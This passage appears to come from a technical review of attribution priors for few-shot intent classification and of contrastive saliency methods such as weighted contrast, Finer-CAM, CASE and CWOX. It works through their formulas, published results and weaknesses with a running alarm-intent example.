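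The 2021 paper also reports 75.56, 74.04 and 87.99 for a RoBERTa classifier in the same five-example setting. These figures match the CAP baseline to the second decimal on all three datasets. This is very unlikely to be chance, so the CAP researchers probably took the figures from earlier work, although they don't cite the 2021 paper. If so, the baseline and the guided models may have had different training examples and settings, and those differences could explain some of the apparent gain from using any prior. They don't affect comparisons between the priors.

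Methods without attributions can also do better. Zhang, Bui and colleagues first trained RoBERTa on unlabelled requests from six intent datasets, teaching it to recognise a request with some of its words masked. They then combined cross-entropy with a supervised contrastive loss. This reached 82.03 percent accuracy on HWU64, 80.86 on Banking77 and 92.34 on CLINC150, more than any prior achieved. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the first stage used many more requests than the five per intent. With the contrastive loss alone, accuracy was about 76.0, 76.8 and 88.2 percent, below the results with CAP.

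### Full training data and adversarial texts

With all of Banking77's training data, test accuracy was 92.63 percent without a prior, 92.82 with LIME, 93.02 with Integrated Gradients, 93.41 with CAP and 93.51 with the hybrid. This order fits the argument for CAP better than the five-example results do. The hybrid classified about 27 more test queries correctly than the baseline did, and three more than CAP.

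The differences were much larger on adversarial texts, which GPT-4o wrote to mislead the classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Prior | HWU64, five examples | Banking77, five examples | CLINC150, five examples | Banking77, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.36 | 53.82 | 71.70 | 70.29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 65.80 | 56.57 | 72.29 | 77.91 |
| LIME | 66.96 | 56.96 | 74.49 | 75.85 |
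| CAP | 66.31 | 57.24 | 73.39 | 78.20 |
| Hybrid | 70.63 | 58.05 | 74.70 | 84.97 |

GPT-4o produced the texts in two ways. In the first, it added one or two keywords from another intent to a test request without changing the request's meaning. For example, this attack might change "check my alarm" to "check the alarm I set". A classifier that relies on "set" would misclassify the new request, so the attack directly tests whether a classifier can distinguish confusable classes.

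In the second, the researchers had GPT-4o replace a request's keywords with those of another intent and instructed it to make the new text belong to that other intent. "Check my alarm" could become "set my alarm", whose correct label is set_alarm. The researchers describe the replacement as a way to mislead the classifier, which suggests they still counted the original label as correct. If so, a classifier would lose points for classifying the new text correctly. They don't report separate results for the two kinds of text, so the effect on the totals is unknown.

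The keywords in both attacks came from CAP's scores, which makes the test less independent. This could favour the guided models, because their training involved scores for the same words, or put them at a disadvantage if they had come to depend on those words. A fairer test would use keywords chosen by people or by a method not used in training. The rival intents were chosen at random, so many of the attacks probably didn't involve close classes.

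### Did the priors help with confusable classes?

Accuracy rose on all three datasets with LIME priors, by 1.25 to 4.46 points, and adversarial accuracy rose too. LIME priors could still amplify confusion between classes with shared keywords, because overall gains can hide losses on a few close pairs. The researchers don't show such a loss. Counting the errors on each confusable pair before and after training with LIME scores would test for it.

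One chart shows where the hybrid corrected the baseline's errors on Banking77 with five examples per intent. The errors are grouped into difficulty levels by how many words the correct and wrongly predicted intents share. The hybrid corrected the most errors at levels 3 and 4, where the overlap was high. But the baseline had also made most of its errors between overlapping intents, so a higher count there doesn't necessarily mean that the method helps more with close classes. If 70 of 100 errors were at the difficult levels and training corrected a fifth of the errors at every level, 14 of the 20 corrections would be at the difficult levels. A better measure would be the share of errors corrected at each level, with new errors counted against the method.

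The researchers also don't compare how much the classes' keywords overlap under CAP and under LIME. They must have had the figures, because they built a keyword list for each class from CAP scores and measured the overlap between the lists when preparing the adversarial texts. Less overlap under CAP would be the most direct evidence that it highlights discriminative cues.

Another missing comparison is with a version of CAP that lacks the list of intents. CAP also differs from LIME in its transform, its regression and its choice of deleted words, so a difference in their results can't show how much the list contributes.

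### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two further measures check whether the highlighted words matter to the prediction. Comprehensiveness is the relative fall in the predicted class's probability when one deletes the highlighted words, and sufficiency is the relative fall when one keeps only those words:

$$\text{Com} = \frac{p(x) - p(x \setminus r)}{p(x)}, \qquad \text{Suf} = \frac{p(x) - p(r)}{p(x)}$$

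Here x is the full text, r is the set of highlighted words and x \ r is the text without them. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. Some researchers, including Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya, do not divide by p(x).

On full Banking77, CAP did clearly better than LIME on both measures. Comprehensiveness was 56.7 percent without a prior, 62.9 with LIME and 68.0 with CAP. Sufficiency, where lower is better, was 35.9 without a prior, 32.2 with LIME and 24.3 with CAP. The hybrid improved on CAP only slightly. With five examples per intent, the results were less clear. The researchers rank the hybrid's sufficiency of 30.7 on HWU64 second among all the methods, but their table has three lower values, including 29.8 for CAP alone.

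Neither measure tests whether the highlighted words separate a class from its rival. In the 77-class alarm classifier, both prefer the shared keyword:

| Highlighted word | Comprehensiveness, all 77 classes | Sufficiency, all 77 classes | Comprehensiveness, two alarm classes | Sufficiency, two alarm classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "alarm" | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.32 |
| "check" | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0 |

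The last two columns use the probability of query_alarm given that the request belongs to one of the two alarm intents. With this probability, "check" is the better explanation by both measures. Other evaluations of explanations for confusable classes could use it without new experiments on people, since calculating it requires only the probabilities of the two classes.

The effect of training on these measures isn't consistent either. When Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya trained BERT on ATIS to follow their grammatical marks, its explanations matched the marks better and sufficiency improved from 0.11 to 0.06, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.49 to 0.45. They had marked about four words per request, so BERT may have learned to concentrate on fewer words without each one becoming essential to its prediction.

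### Matching a prior without relying on it

A classifier can produce the desired explanation while basing its predictions on other words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, looked for this in classifiers that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The prior consisted of words that people had highlighted. They trained each version of the classifier from 15 random starting points, then explained it with methods not used in training. They scored agreement with the human highlights on a scale where 100 means every highlighted word ranks above all other words and 50 corresponds to a random ranking.

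One version applied the penalty to the attention weights in the network's last layer, which set how much information that layer takes from each word. Agreement rose from 35.6 to 78.6 for these weights but barely changed for DecompX, a method that traces each word's contribution through all the layers (58.5 before, 58.4 after). Training had changed the last layer in a way that reduced the penalty, but there was little sign that the network relied more on the highlighted words.

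Another version of the penalty used the gradient multiplied by the input, which is closer to the Integrated Gradients scores in CAP because it depends on the whole network. This version was harder to satisfy, and ordinary joint training raised agreement only from 50.7 to 53.8. When Ferreira and colleagues forced the penalty down to nearly the lowest value they could achieve, agreement rose to 81.5. Agreement also rose under the other attribution methods, so the network now relied more on the highlighted words. But its macro F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.6 on similar reviews and from 91.0 to 75.8 on a set of longer ones.

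The attention penalty raised the score on those longer reviews from 91.0 to 93.1, even though the network's reliance on the highlighted words hardly changed. Much of this gain came from having fewer very poor runs. Priors might likewise stabilise training with five examples per intent. The CAP researchers don't report how closely RoBERTa's final attributions matched the prior, and they didn't examine the trained model with a second attribution method. Their gains therefore don't show that RoBERTa learned to use words like "check".

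The film reviews had only two classes, and Ferreira and colleagues used a single pretrained model. It is unknown whether forcing agreement lowers accuracy as much with 77 intents. The drop might be larger if the prior favors shared keywords, because the classifier would have to rely on words that can't separate the classes.

### When a prior lowers accuracy

Experiments on images suggest that a poor prior can do harm. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to make their Grad-CAM maps match masks from Segment Anything, a general model for outlining objects. These masks sometimes covered the background instead of the object. Accuracy was lower with the masks than without guidance on six of eight image collections, with the largest fall from 74.9 to 72.0 percent. On one collection, accuracy rose from 77.4 to 80.0 percent. Hong and colleagues nevertheless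 describe the masks as an improvement over no guidance.

They then trained a second network to help the classifier by producing masks that keep only the parts of a picture that make the correct class probable. Accuracy was higher with these masks than without guidance on six of the eight collections. This shows that the content of a prior matters, but the masks still explain only why a picture belongs to its class. A mask of a whole bird could satisfy the second network's objective for both Blue Grosbeak and Grandala.

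The benefit also depends on how the test data differ from the training data. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), attribution priors improved results on medical images when the training and test sets came from different distributions, but made results worse when the distributions were the same. The samples were small, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. For text, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reports that earlier results of training on highlighted words varied.

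Shuffling each text's scores among its words and retraining would show whether the gains from CAP depend on which words it highlights. If accuracy rose as much as with the real scores, the penalty would be working as a general safeguard against overfitting. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) used a similar control for models that write an explanation with each answer. Models trained on shuffled explanations were less robust than models trained on the real ones, so the content of the explanations mattered in that case.

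No independent replication of CAP seems to have appeared by October 2026. *Where Not to Learn* (2026), a related study of images, includes controls that would also suit CAP. It compares classifiers trained with an attribution penalty based on object masks to classifiers trained without the penalty on images altered using the same masks, for example by removing the background. This separates the benefit of the penalty from the benefit of knowing where the object is. The equivalent for CAP would be to delete low-scoring words from some training requests and train with cross-entropy alone.

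## Methods that explain one class against another

Contrastive attribution methods include the rival class in the calculation of the scores, whereas CAP only lists rival classes in a prompt. The simplest contrastive method explains the difference between two logits. For "check my alarm", it gives "check" a score of 1 and "alarm" a score of 0 once someone has chosen set_alarm as the contrast class, but with 77 intents there are 76 candidates. The methods differ mainly in which candidates they subtract, how much they subtract and at what stage. Their developers tested nearly all of them on photographs, so most of the evidence concerns birds and everyday objects rather than words.

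### Mean, max and weighted contrast

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, considered three ways of combining the rivals. Let A_t be the attribution scores for the logit of the target class t, and let n be the number of classes. The mean contrast subtracts the average explanation of all the other classes. The max contrast subtracts only the explanation of r, the rival with the highest logit. The weighted contrast, which they propose, subtracts a weighted average:

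$$A_t - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s\neq t}A_s, \qquad A_t - A_r, \qquad A_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s A_s$$

The weights come from a softmax over every class except the target, so likely rivals count most:

$$\alpha_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k\neq t}e^{z_k}}$$

In the alarm classifier, the scores for "alarm" and "check" are as follows, with "alarm" first in each cell:

| Explanation of query_alarm | 3 classes | 77 classes | 77 classes, weights doubled |
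|---|---|---|---|
| Logit alone | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 6 / 2 |
| Mean contrast | 1.5 / 1 | 2.96 / 1 | 5.92 / 2 |
| Max contrast | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.14 / 1 | 2.37 / 1 | 0.94 / 2 |

With 77 classes, the mean contrast changes almost nothing, because set_alarm makes up only one seventy-sixth of the average. The weighted contrast also ranks "alarm" first, because set_alarm, though by far the strongest single rival, holds only 21 percent of the weight, and the 75 unrelated classes share the rest. Doubling all the classifier's weights makes it more confident and raises set_alarm's share to 84 percent, which puts "check" first. So whether the weighted contrast finds the discriminative cue depends on how far the classifier has ruled out the unrelated classes.

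### Why weighted contrast is a softmax gradient

The weighted contrast turns out to be closely related to an ordinary explanation of the class's probability. In Lerma and Lucas's formula for the gradient of a probability, the sum runs over all classes, including the target. Moving the target's term out of the sum leaves

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x} = p_t\Big((1-p_t)\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x} - \sum_{s\neq t} p_s\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial x}\Big)$$

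The rivals' probabilities add up to 1 − p_t, so dividing each of them by 1 − p_t gives exactly the weights α_s. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x} = p_t(1-p_t)\Big(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x} - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial x}\Big)$$

The bracket is the weighted contrast for gradients. The factor in front is the same for every word or pixel, so it changes the size of the scores but not their ranking. In the 77-class alarm classifier, the factor is 0.232. Multiplying 2.37 and 1 by it gives the probability gradients, 0.55 for "alarm" and 0.23 for "check".

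A programmer can get a weighted contrast by starting the backward pass from the softmax output instead of the logit. This takes one backward pass rather than one per class, and it cancels anything that raises all logits equally. It works for gradients and for Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, because both are linear in the gradient at the input. It doesn't work for Integrated Gradients, because the probabilities, and therefore the weights, change along the path from the baseline.

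The bracket is also the gradient of the log-odds, log(p_t / (1 − p_t)), so the weighted contrast explains why the model predicted this class rather than any of the others. It explains why the model predicted query_alarm rather than set_alarm in particular only when set_alarm has nearly all the remaining probability.

### A reproduction on bird photographs

In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated Wang and Wang's main experiments with their own code. In one experiment, they changed the pixels of ImageNet photographs by at most 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that each explanation marked as favourable to the target class. Across nine networks, following the plain logit explanation or the mean contrast raised the target class's logit, while following the max or weighted contrast raised its probability and the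 network's accuracy. Raising the target's logit may not raise its probability, because the same change can also raise the logits of rival classes.

The other main experiment used VGG-16, an image network, on the bird species of CUB-200. Eriksson and colleagues kept only images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. They made a Grad-CAM map with positive and negative regions, then blurred everything except the positive regions or everything except the negative ones. They compared the top two classes by relative probability, which is e^{z_1} / (e^{z_1} + e^{z_2}) for the top class and ignores all other classes.

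| Relative probability of the explained class | Top class, original map | Top class, weighted map | Runner-up, original map | Runner-up, weighted map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Only positive regions sharp | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Only negative regions sharp | 0.428 | 0.271 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The difference is clearest for the runner-up class. The regions that the original map marked in its favour brought it close to a tie with the top class, while those marked by the weighted map put it clearly ahead, so they contained evidence that separates the two species. Filling the removed parts with zeros or average colours instead of a blur gave similar results.

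Eriksson and colleagues weren't surprised by these numbers. They point out that an explanation computed from probabilities should do better than one computed from logits when the test also measures probabilities. They also consider the 2022 paper mainly an explanation of an existing method, because researchers had long back-propagated from the softmax output and the Grad-CAM paper mentions the option.

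They found several mistakes and gaps in the original paper. It gave the limit on pixel changes as 0.001, but its authors confirmed when asked that they had used 0.003. The equations for the pixel changes contained errors, and a bird in the first illustration had the wrong label. The paper also didn't say that its VGG-16 was the version with batch normalisation. The reproduction still confirmed the numerical pattern, but the look of the heat maps is less certain. The reproduced maps had much larger negative areas than the published ones, probably because the original paper didn't explain how it drew them. How much of a bird appears to count against a species may therefore depend on a display setting.

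#### When one class dominates

The weighted map helped less on images where the runner-up had a probability below 0.1. The top class had an average relative probability of 0.985 on these images, and keeping only its positive regions gave 0.981 with the original map and 0.979 with the weighted one. Because the starting value was already so high, this measure had little room to show a benefit. For the negative regions, the value was 0.442 with the original map and 0.351 with the weighted one, which is a benefit but a smaller one than before.

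Eriksson and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the runner-up in such images often has a probability below 0.001, close to that of the third class, so the weighted average mixes many rival classes whose explanations cancel out. Second, explanations of classes with high logits tend to have larger scores, about three to four times as large for a dominant class, so the subtracted part is comparatively small. They propose normalising the explanations before weighting them, but didn't test this.

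High confidence alone doesn't remove the contrast, because the weights α_s don't depend on the target's probability. Tripling all the weights in the 77-class alarm classifier gives query_alarm a probability of 0.95, but set_alarm still has 99 percent of the rivals' weight, so the weighted contrast is 0.08 for "alarm" and 3 for "check". The contrast disappears when no class stands out among the rivals.

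In their reproduction, Eriksson and colleagues also tried other explanation methods and networks. XGrad-CAM, a variant that weights the feature maps differently, behaved like Grad-CAM. FullGrad, which also accounts for the network's bias terms, produced entirely negative maps until they normalised them. On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, most Grad-CAM maps made no sense with or without contrast. A method that follows the transformer's attention from layer to layer did separate rice from noodles in a picture of a meal.

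### Finer-CAM

On one photograph, Grad-CAM produces almost the same heat map for the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala. Zhang and colleagues trace this to the last layer of the classifier. When Grad-CAM uses the feature maps directly before a linear classifier, it weights each one by the classifier's own weight for that feature map and class, up to a constant. Two classes with similar weights therefore get heat maps that combine the same feature maps in similar proportions. Zhang and colleagues compared the weights for every pair of classes in several datasets using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional. Most pairs had low similarity, but each class tended to have high similarity with a few others.

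Finer-CAM subtracts a neighbour's weights before combining the feature maps:

$$w_k^{c,d} = w_k^c - \gamma\,w_k^d$$

Here w_k^c is the Grad-CAM weight of feature map k for the target class c, d is a similar class, and γ sets the strength of the comparison. At γ = 0 the result is ordinary Grad-CAM, and at γ = 1 it explains the full logit difference. The default is 0.6, with an average over three similar classes:

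$$H_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{3}\sum_{d}\sum_k (w_k^c - 0.6\,w_k^d)\,M_k\Big)$$

The ReLU comes last, because subtracting finished heat maps gives noisy results, as Zhang and colleagues show.

The default strength, γ = 0.6, is too weak for the alarm classifier. With set_alarm as the only rival, "alarm" scores 3 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.2 and "check" scores 1, so the shared word ranks higher unless γ exceeds two thirds. Adding two unrelated classes as rivals widens the gap, because averaging cuts the amount subtracted to a third and leaves "alarm" at 2.4. Three rivals suit birds better, since a species may have several close relatives with the same body colour.

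#### The relative confidence drop

Zhang and colleagues argue that a good contrastive map should mark pixels whose removal hurts the target class but hardly affects similar classes. They measure this with the relative confidence drop:

$$RD = (p_c - p'_c) - (p_d - p'_d)$$

The probabilities p_c and p_d belong to the target class and the most similar class before masking, and p'_c and p'_d are the values after masking the highest-scoring pixels. They trained a linear classifier on image features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The results for Grad-CAM on CUB-200 were as follows:

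| Measure | Grad-CAM | Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Relative drop, top 5 percent of pixels | 0.101 | 0.112 |
| Relative drop, top 10 percent of pixels | 0.113 | 0.121 |
| Localisation | 0.582 | 0.629 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.024 | 0.024 |

The gain in relative drop is small but consistent. Zhang and colleagues applied the subtraction to three heat map methods on five datasets, with image features from two models, and masked either 5 or 10 percent of the pixels. The relative drop rose in 59 of the 60 comparisons. The exception was Score-CAM on a dataset of 525 bird species, where it fell from 0.042 to 0.036.

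Deletion tracks only the target class's probability as pixels are progressively removed, and the score barely changed. Zhang and colleagues reply that the whole deletion curve is a poor test for small details and ignores similar classes. The objection is fair, but it leaves the relative drop as the main evidence, and Finer-CAM comes close to optimising that measure directly, because it weights the feature maps by a difference between two classes and the measure is a difference between the same classes' losses. Zhang and colleagues note that comparing with the second predicted class does optimise the relative drop directly. On the 525 bird species, this choice gave a relative drop of 0.198, against 0.192 for the average over three rivals and 0.174 for ordinary Grad-CAM.

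Because the measure uses probabilities, it can also give high scores to evidence that the two classes share. If masking removes all the evidence for both classes, both probabilities fall to nearly zero and the relative drop is about p_c − p_d, which is large for any confident prediction. Deleting the shared word "alarm" in the 77-class classifier therefore counts nearly as much as deleting "check". The relative probability that Eriksson and colleagues used avoids this problem because it doesn't change when "alarm" is deleted.

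Localisation measures how much of the heat falls inside a box around the object. The higher score means that Finer-CAM removes heat from the background, perhaps because similar birds live in similar places. The score doesn't distinguish heat on the wing from heat on the body, since both are inside the box. The body-part labels in CUB-200 could be used to test this, but Zhang and colleagues used only the attribute labels, and only for examples. In one example, the classifier relied mainly on a crest, which was among the three attributes that best separated the bird from its closest relative.

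Zhang and colleagues show failures in which both Grad-CAM and Finer-CAM highlight large areas outside the object. They report that this often happens when the classifier's prediction is wrong, which is when people may most need the method.

### Removing a shared direction

*CASE* replaces subtraction with a projection. The method first finds the three classes that the model most often confuses with the target, using a table of its errors on validation data. It then averages those classes' gradients and removes from the target's gradient the part that lies along this average:

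$$g_\perp = g_t - \frac{g_t\cdot\bar g}{\lVert\bar g\rVert^2}\,\bar g$$

The target's gradient is g_t, and the average gradient of the confused classes is ḡ. Subtracting the component of g_t that lies along ḡ leaves a vector whose dot product with ḡ (the sum of the products of matching entries) is zero. Multiplying this vector by the feature maps and discarding negative values gives the heat map.

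In the alarm example, the gradient of each logit is its list of word weights. For "check", "my" and "alarm", the lists are (1, 0, 3) for query_alarm and (0, 0, 3) for set_alarm. The fraction is 9/9 = 1, so projection and subtraction both give (1, 0, 0). If "alarm" has a weight of 6 for set_alarm, the results differ:

| Method | "check" | "my" | "alarm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 1 | 0 | −3 |
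| Projection | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Projection removes "alarm" as a shared word, however large its weight for the rival class. Subtraction shows that "alarm" counts against query_alarm in this comparison. The logits are now 4 for query_alarm and 6 for set_alarm, so the classifier gets "check my alarm" wrong. The subtracted scores add up to the logit difference of −2 and identify "alarm" as the cause of the error. The projected scores contain only support for query_alarm, so they can't explain why the classifier chose set_alarm.

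Projection has an advantage when the method averages several rivals. Multiplying ḡ by any nonzero number leaves the result unchanged, so adding two rivals with all-zero weights wouldn't dilute the correction, whereas it would in Finer-CAM. But real rivals have weights of their own, which can interfere with the correction. Suppose that set_alarm also gives the absent word "set" a weight of 3. "Set" contributes nothing to "check my alarm", but it lengthens set_alarm's gradient and cuts the fraction from 1 to 9/18. "Alarm" then keeps a score of 1.5 and ranks above "check" again, while subtraction still gives it 0.

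In images, the projection produced the most class-specific maps in the test that compared the predicted class with the runner-up. To see whether this came at the cost of finding pixels that matter, Williamson and colleagues ran their masking test on all four networks, with these average falls in the predicted class's probability:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
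| *CASE* | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.187 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.102 |
| Score-CAM | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.170 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.135 |
| LayerCAM | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.154 |

On ConvNeXt, the projection did significantly better than Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM. On DenseNet and ResNet, no difference was significant. On VGG, only LayerCAM and Score-CAM did significantly better than the projection. Williamson and colleagues write that Grad-CAM++ also beat it, but by their own figures Grad-CAM++ did worse, with a drop of 0.102.

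The test measures only the predicted class, so it can give high scores to maps of shared evidence. Williamson and colleagues recommend their method for showing what separates plausible classes, but accept that a non-contrastive method may be preferable for someone who only wants the largest drop.

The projection would leave almost nothing if the target's gradient were nearly parallel to the average gradient of its rivals, which is most likely when the classes are very similar. In 4,774 maps, the remaining gradient was always at least one ten-thousandth as long as the original, so no map was empty. Some could still have been weak, since even a remainder of 1 percent is well above that threshold. Display software that scales each map to its own maximum would make a weak map look as strong as any other.

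### Contrast with everything else

Earlier methods contrasted a class with all others at once. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, started from layer-wise relevance propagation, which gave almost identical maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" on photographs with both animals. They built an artificial "non-zebra" class and subtracted its map:

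$$R_{\text{contrast}} = \max(0,\; R_{\text{zebra}} - R_{\text{non-zebra}})$$

They built this opposite class in two ways. The first spreads the zebra's score evenly over all the other classes and passes it back through the network. The second reverses the sign of the zebra's weights in the last layer. In both versions, the opposite class starts with a total score equal to the zebra's logit, so its map and the zebra's map have the same total and can be subtracted without rescaling. With either version, the zebra map covered only the zebras and the elephant map only the elephants.

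Gu and colleagues then covered a patch of 9 by 9 pixels at the highest point of each map and measured how far the class's score fell. On AlexNet, an early image network, the score fell by 0.162 with the ordinary relevance map, 0.209 with the even spread and 0.203 with reversed weights. The differences were smaller on VGG16, where the same three methods gave falls of 0.371, 0.384 and 0.391, and Guided Backpropagation gave a larger fall of 0.448. Guided Backpropagation produces nearly the same map for every class, so a method that ignores the class can do well on this test too.

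Gu and colleagues say in their conclusion that explanations for similar classes remain similar. The method's construction makes this likely. When the contrast is spread evenly over ImageNet's other 999 classes, any one class similar to the target has very little influence, just as set_alarm does in a mean contrast. The version with reversed weights doesn't use the rival classes' weights, so it can't show what separates the target from any particular class.

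### Explaining groups first, then their members

In *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) present CWOX, a method that explains all the likely classes of an image together. It first explains the group of confusable classes as a whole, which keeps the shared evidence that a contrast removes.

It learns the groups from the classifier's outputs. For each training image, it lists the most likely classes as if they were the words of a short document. A topic model then groups class names that often appear in the same lists. For one photograph with two instruments, the top five classes split into a group with "cello" and "violin" and another with "acoustic guitar", "banjo" and "electric guitar". These groups can differ from dictionary categories. "Screwdriver" ended up near "syringe" because the two look alike to the classifier, and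 "mouse" with "computer keyboard" because they often appear in the same pictures.

The method then makes two kinds of heat map:

$$\hat H_G = \mathrm{ReLU}(H_G - H_{\text{other groups}}), \qquad \hat H_c = \mathrm{supp}(\hat H_G)\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(H_c - H_{G\setminus c})$$

H_G is the map for the whole group G, whose probability is the sum of its members' probabilities. H_{G∖c} is the map for the members of G other than c. The term supp equals 1 where H_G is positive and 0 elsewhere, which restricts the comparison between members to the region that supports the group. In the example, the group maps separated the two instruments. Within the first group, the bottom of the body supported "cello" and the middle of the strings supported "violin".

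The same two stages would suit the alarm classifier. The logit of the group is the logarithm of e^{z_query} + e^{z_set}. Deleting "alarm" lowers it by 3 and deleting "check" lowers it by 0.62, so "alarm" explains the choice of group. Within the group, the difference between the members' logits is attributed entirely to "check".

However, the restriction to the group's region could hide useful cues in text. Suppose "check" has no weight for query_alarm but a weight of −1 for set_alarm. The word still distinguishes the two, but it lowers the group's logit from 3.69 to 3.31. The group stage therefore gives it no positive score, and the restriction removes it from the comparison between members. This problem is less likely with images, because a useful detail usually lies on an object that supports the group.

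Xie and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They removed the most highlighted pixels and tracked the probability of the explained class multiplied by one minus the probability of its group's other members. With Grad-CAM maps on ResNet-50, the weighted fall in this product was 0.068 when they explained every class separately, 0.070 when they contrasted each class with all other top classes at once, and 0.082 when they used two stages. As with Finer-CAM, the test matches the method, because it compares each class with the rest of its group, which the second stage subtracts.

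They also showed 120 students a pair of heat maps and asked them to match the maps to two confusable labels. Half the students had experience with machine learning. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Explanation | Experienced students | First-year students |
|---|---|---|
| Each class separately | 45 percent | 40 percent |
| One-stage contrast by multiplication | 57 percent | 51 percent |
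| CWOX | 83 percent | 75 percent |

The separate maps were useless for this task. But the study doesn't show that grouping the classes helped. The one-stage method in the comparison multiplies one map by the inverse of another, and Xie and colleagues had already found it weaker than one-stage subtraction. They left out one-stage subtraction partly because it gives the same maps as CWOX when all the top classes belong to one group. The students' better results may therefore come from subtraction alone. Matching two maps to two labels also differs from using an explanation to notice that a model is wrong.

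### Choosing the contrast class

Xie and colleagues list five ways earlier work chose the contrast class: all other classes together, any other single class, the second most probable class, a class the user picks, and the class a smaller model predicts. Finer-CAM adds a choice based on similarity, *CASE* one based on past errors, and CWOX one based on learned groups.

The choice of contrast class matters because an unrelated class produces the ordinary explanation. Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, using a photograph that a network had classified as a bull mastiff. They computed a map against each of the other 999 ImageNet classes and concluded that most of the explanations were the same. The natural feature for telling a bull mastiff from a golf ball or a minibus is the dog's face, which ordinary Grad-CAM also highlights.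 When the contrast class was "boxer", a similar breed, the map shifted to the snout. In another example, the explanation for "spoonbill" highlighted the bird's body, but the explanation for "spoonbill rather than flamingo" highlighted its neck.

Finer-CAM shows the same dependence on the rival class. On the 525 bird species, the relative drop was 0.198 with the second predicted class as the rival, 0.178 with the third and 0.174 with the fourth, which is no better than using no rival. Because the measure compares the target with its closest class, the lower score doesn't prove that the explanation against the fourth class was wrong. That explanation may have been right for its own comparison. For a picture of an Andean Siskin, a small yellow finch, the map highlighted the wing, the head or the back depending on which of three similar birds was the rival. It is therefore hard to interpret a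 contrastive heat map without knowing its contrast class.

Some methods take a contrast class from the user but don't quite make the comparison the user asked for. Prabhushankar and colleagues explain "P rather than Q" by back-propagating the cross-entropy loss the network would have if Q were the correct label. The gradient of that loss is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_Q)}{\partial x} = \sum_i p_i\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_Q}{\partial x}$$

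If P has nearly all the probability, the sum is close to the gradient of P's logit, so the result is the logit difference. Otherwise the sum mixes in other classes. In the 77-class alarm classifier, query_alarm has a probability of only 0.36, and the gradient against set_alarm is −1.50 for "alarm" and 0.36 for "check". "Alarm" looks like strong evidence against query_alarm, although it supports both alarm intents equally. Attributing the logit difference directly avoids this problem.

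The runner-up is the easiest choice to automate and adapts to each input, but using it leaves out all other rivals. Eriksson and colleagues looked at birds for which three species each had a probability above 0.1. With the max contrast, the maps for the top two species were exact opposites, and neither showed anything about the third. The weighted contrast gave similar maps with more detail because it included all the likely species. Its weakness is that many unlikely classes can together outweigh the one close rival, as in the 77-class alarm example.

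A table of past errors can supply a rival even when the runner-up is peculiar to one input, but only if the table contains enough errors. The fully trained RoBERTa classifier made only about three errors per intent on Banking77's test queries, so validation data of the same size could barely supply three rivals for each intent. Williamson and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may fail with little or imbalanced data. In their image tests, using one, three, five or ten confused classes made little difference, so one well-chosen rival may be enough.

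Confusion can also be one-sided. A classifier that relies on "alarm" and defaults to set_alarm will misclassify many query_alarm requests but few set_alarm requests. If the table lists errors by correct class, query_alarm gets set_alarm as its rival, but set_alarm may not get query_alarm. Listing errors by predicted class has the opposite problem. Summing the errors in both directions for each pair of classes would fix this.

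The contrast class can be the whole object instead of a rival class. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP, which compares an image with a text, to look for the red shoulder patches of a blackbird. The prompt "red epaulets" alone gave a weak response. Subtracting the response to "bird" located the patches because it removed the part of the response that the two prompts shared.

For a misclassified input, the natural contrast class is the correct one. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) describes a photograph of a Cactus Wren that a network classified as a Geococcyx (roadrunner). The paper's method, which exchanges features until the prediction changes, marked the bird's head as the reason for "Geococcyx" and the area around its feet as the evidence for "Cactus Wren". Developers can make this comparison on test data, where they know the correct label, but after deployment the label is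 usually unknown. The second-ranked class is a poor substitute if the correct class ranks fifth, because the explanation then shows why the model ranked one wrong answer above another.

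## Contrastive explanations of text, and whether they help people

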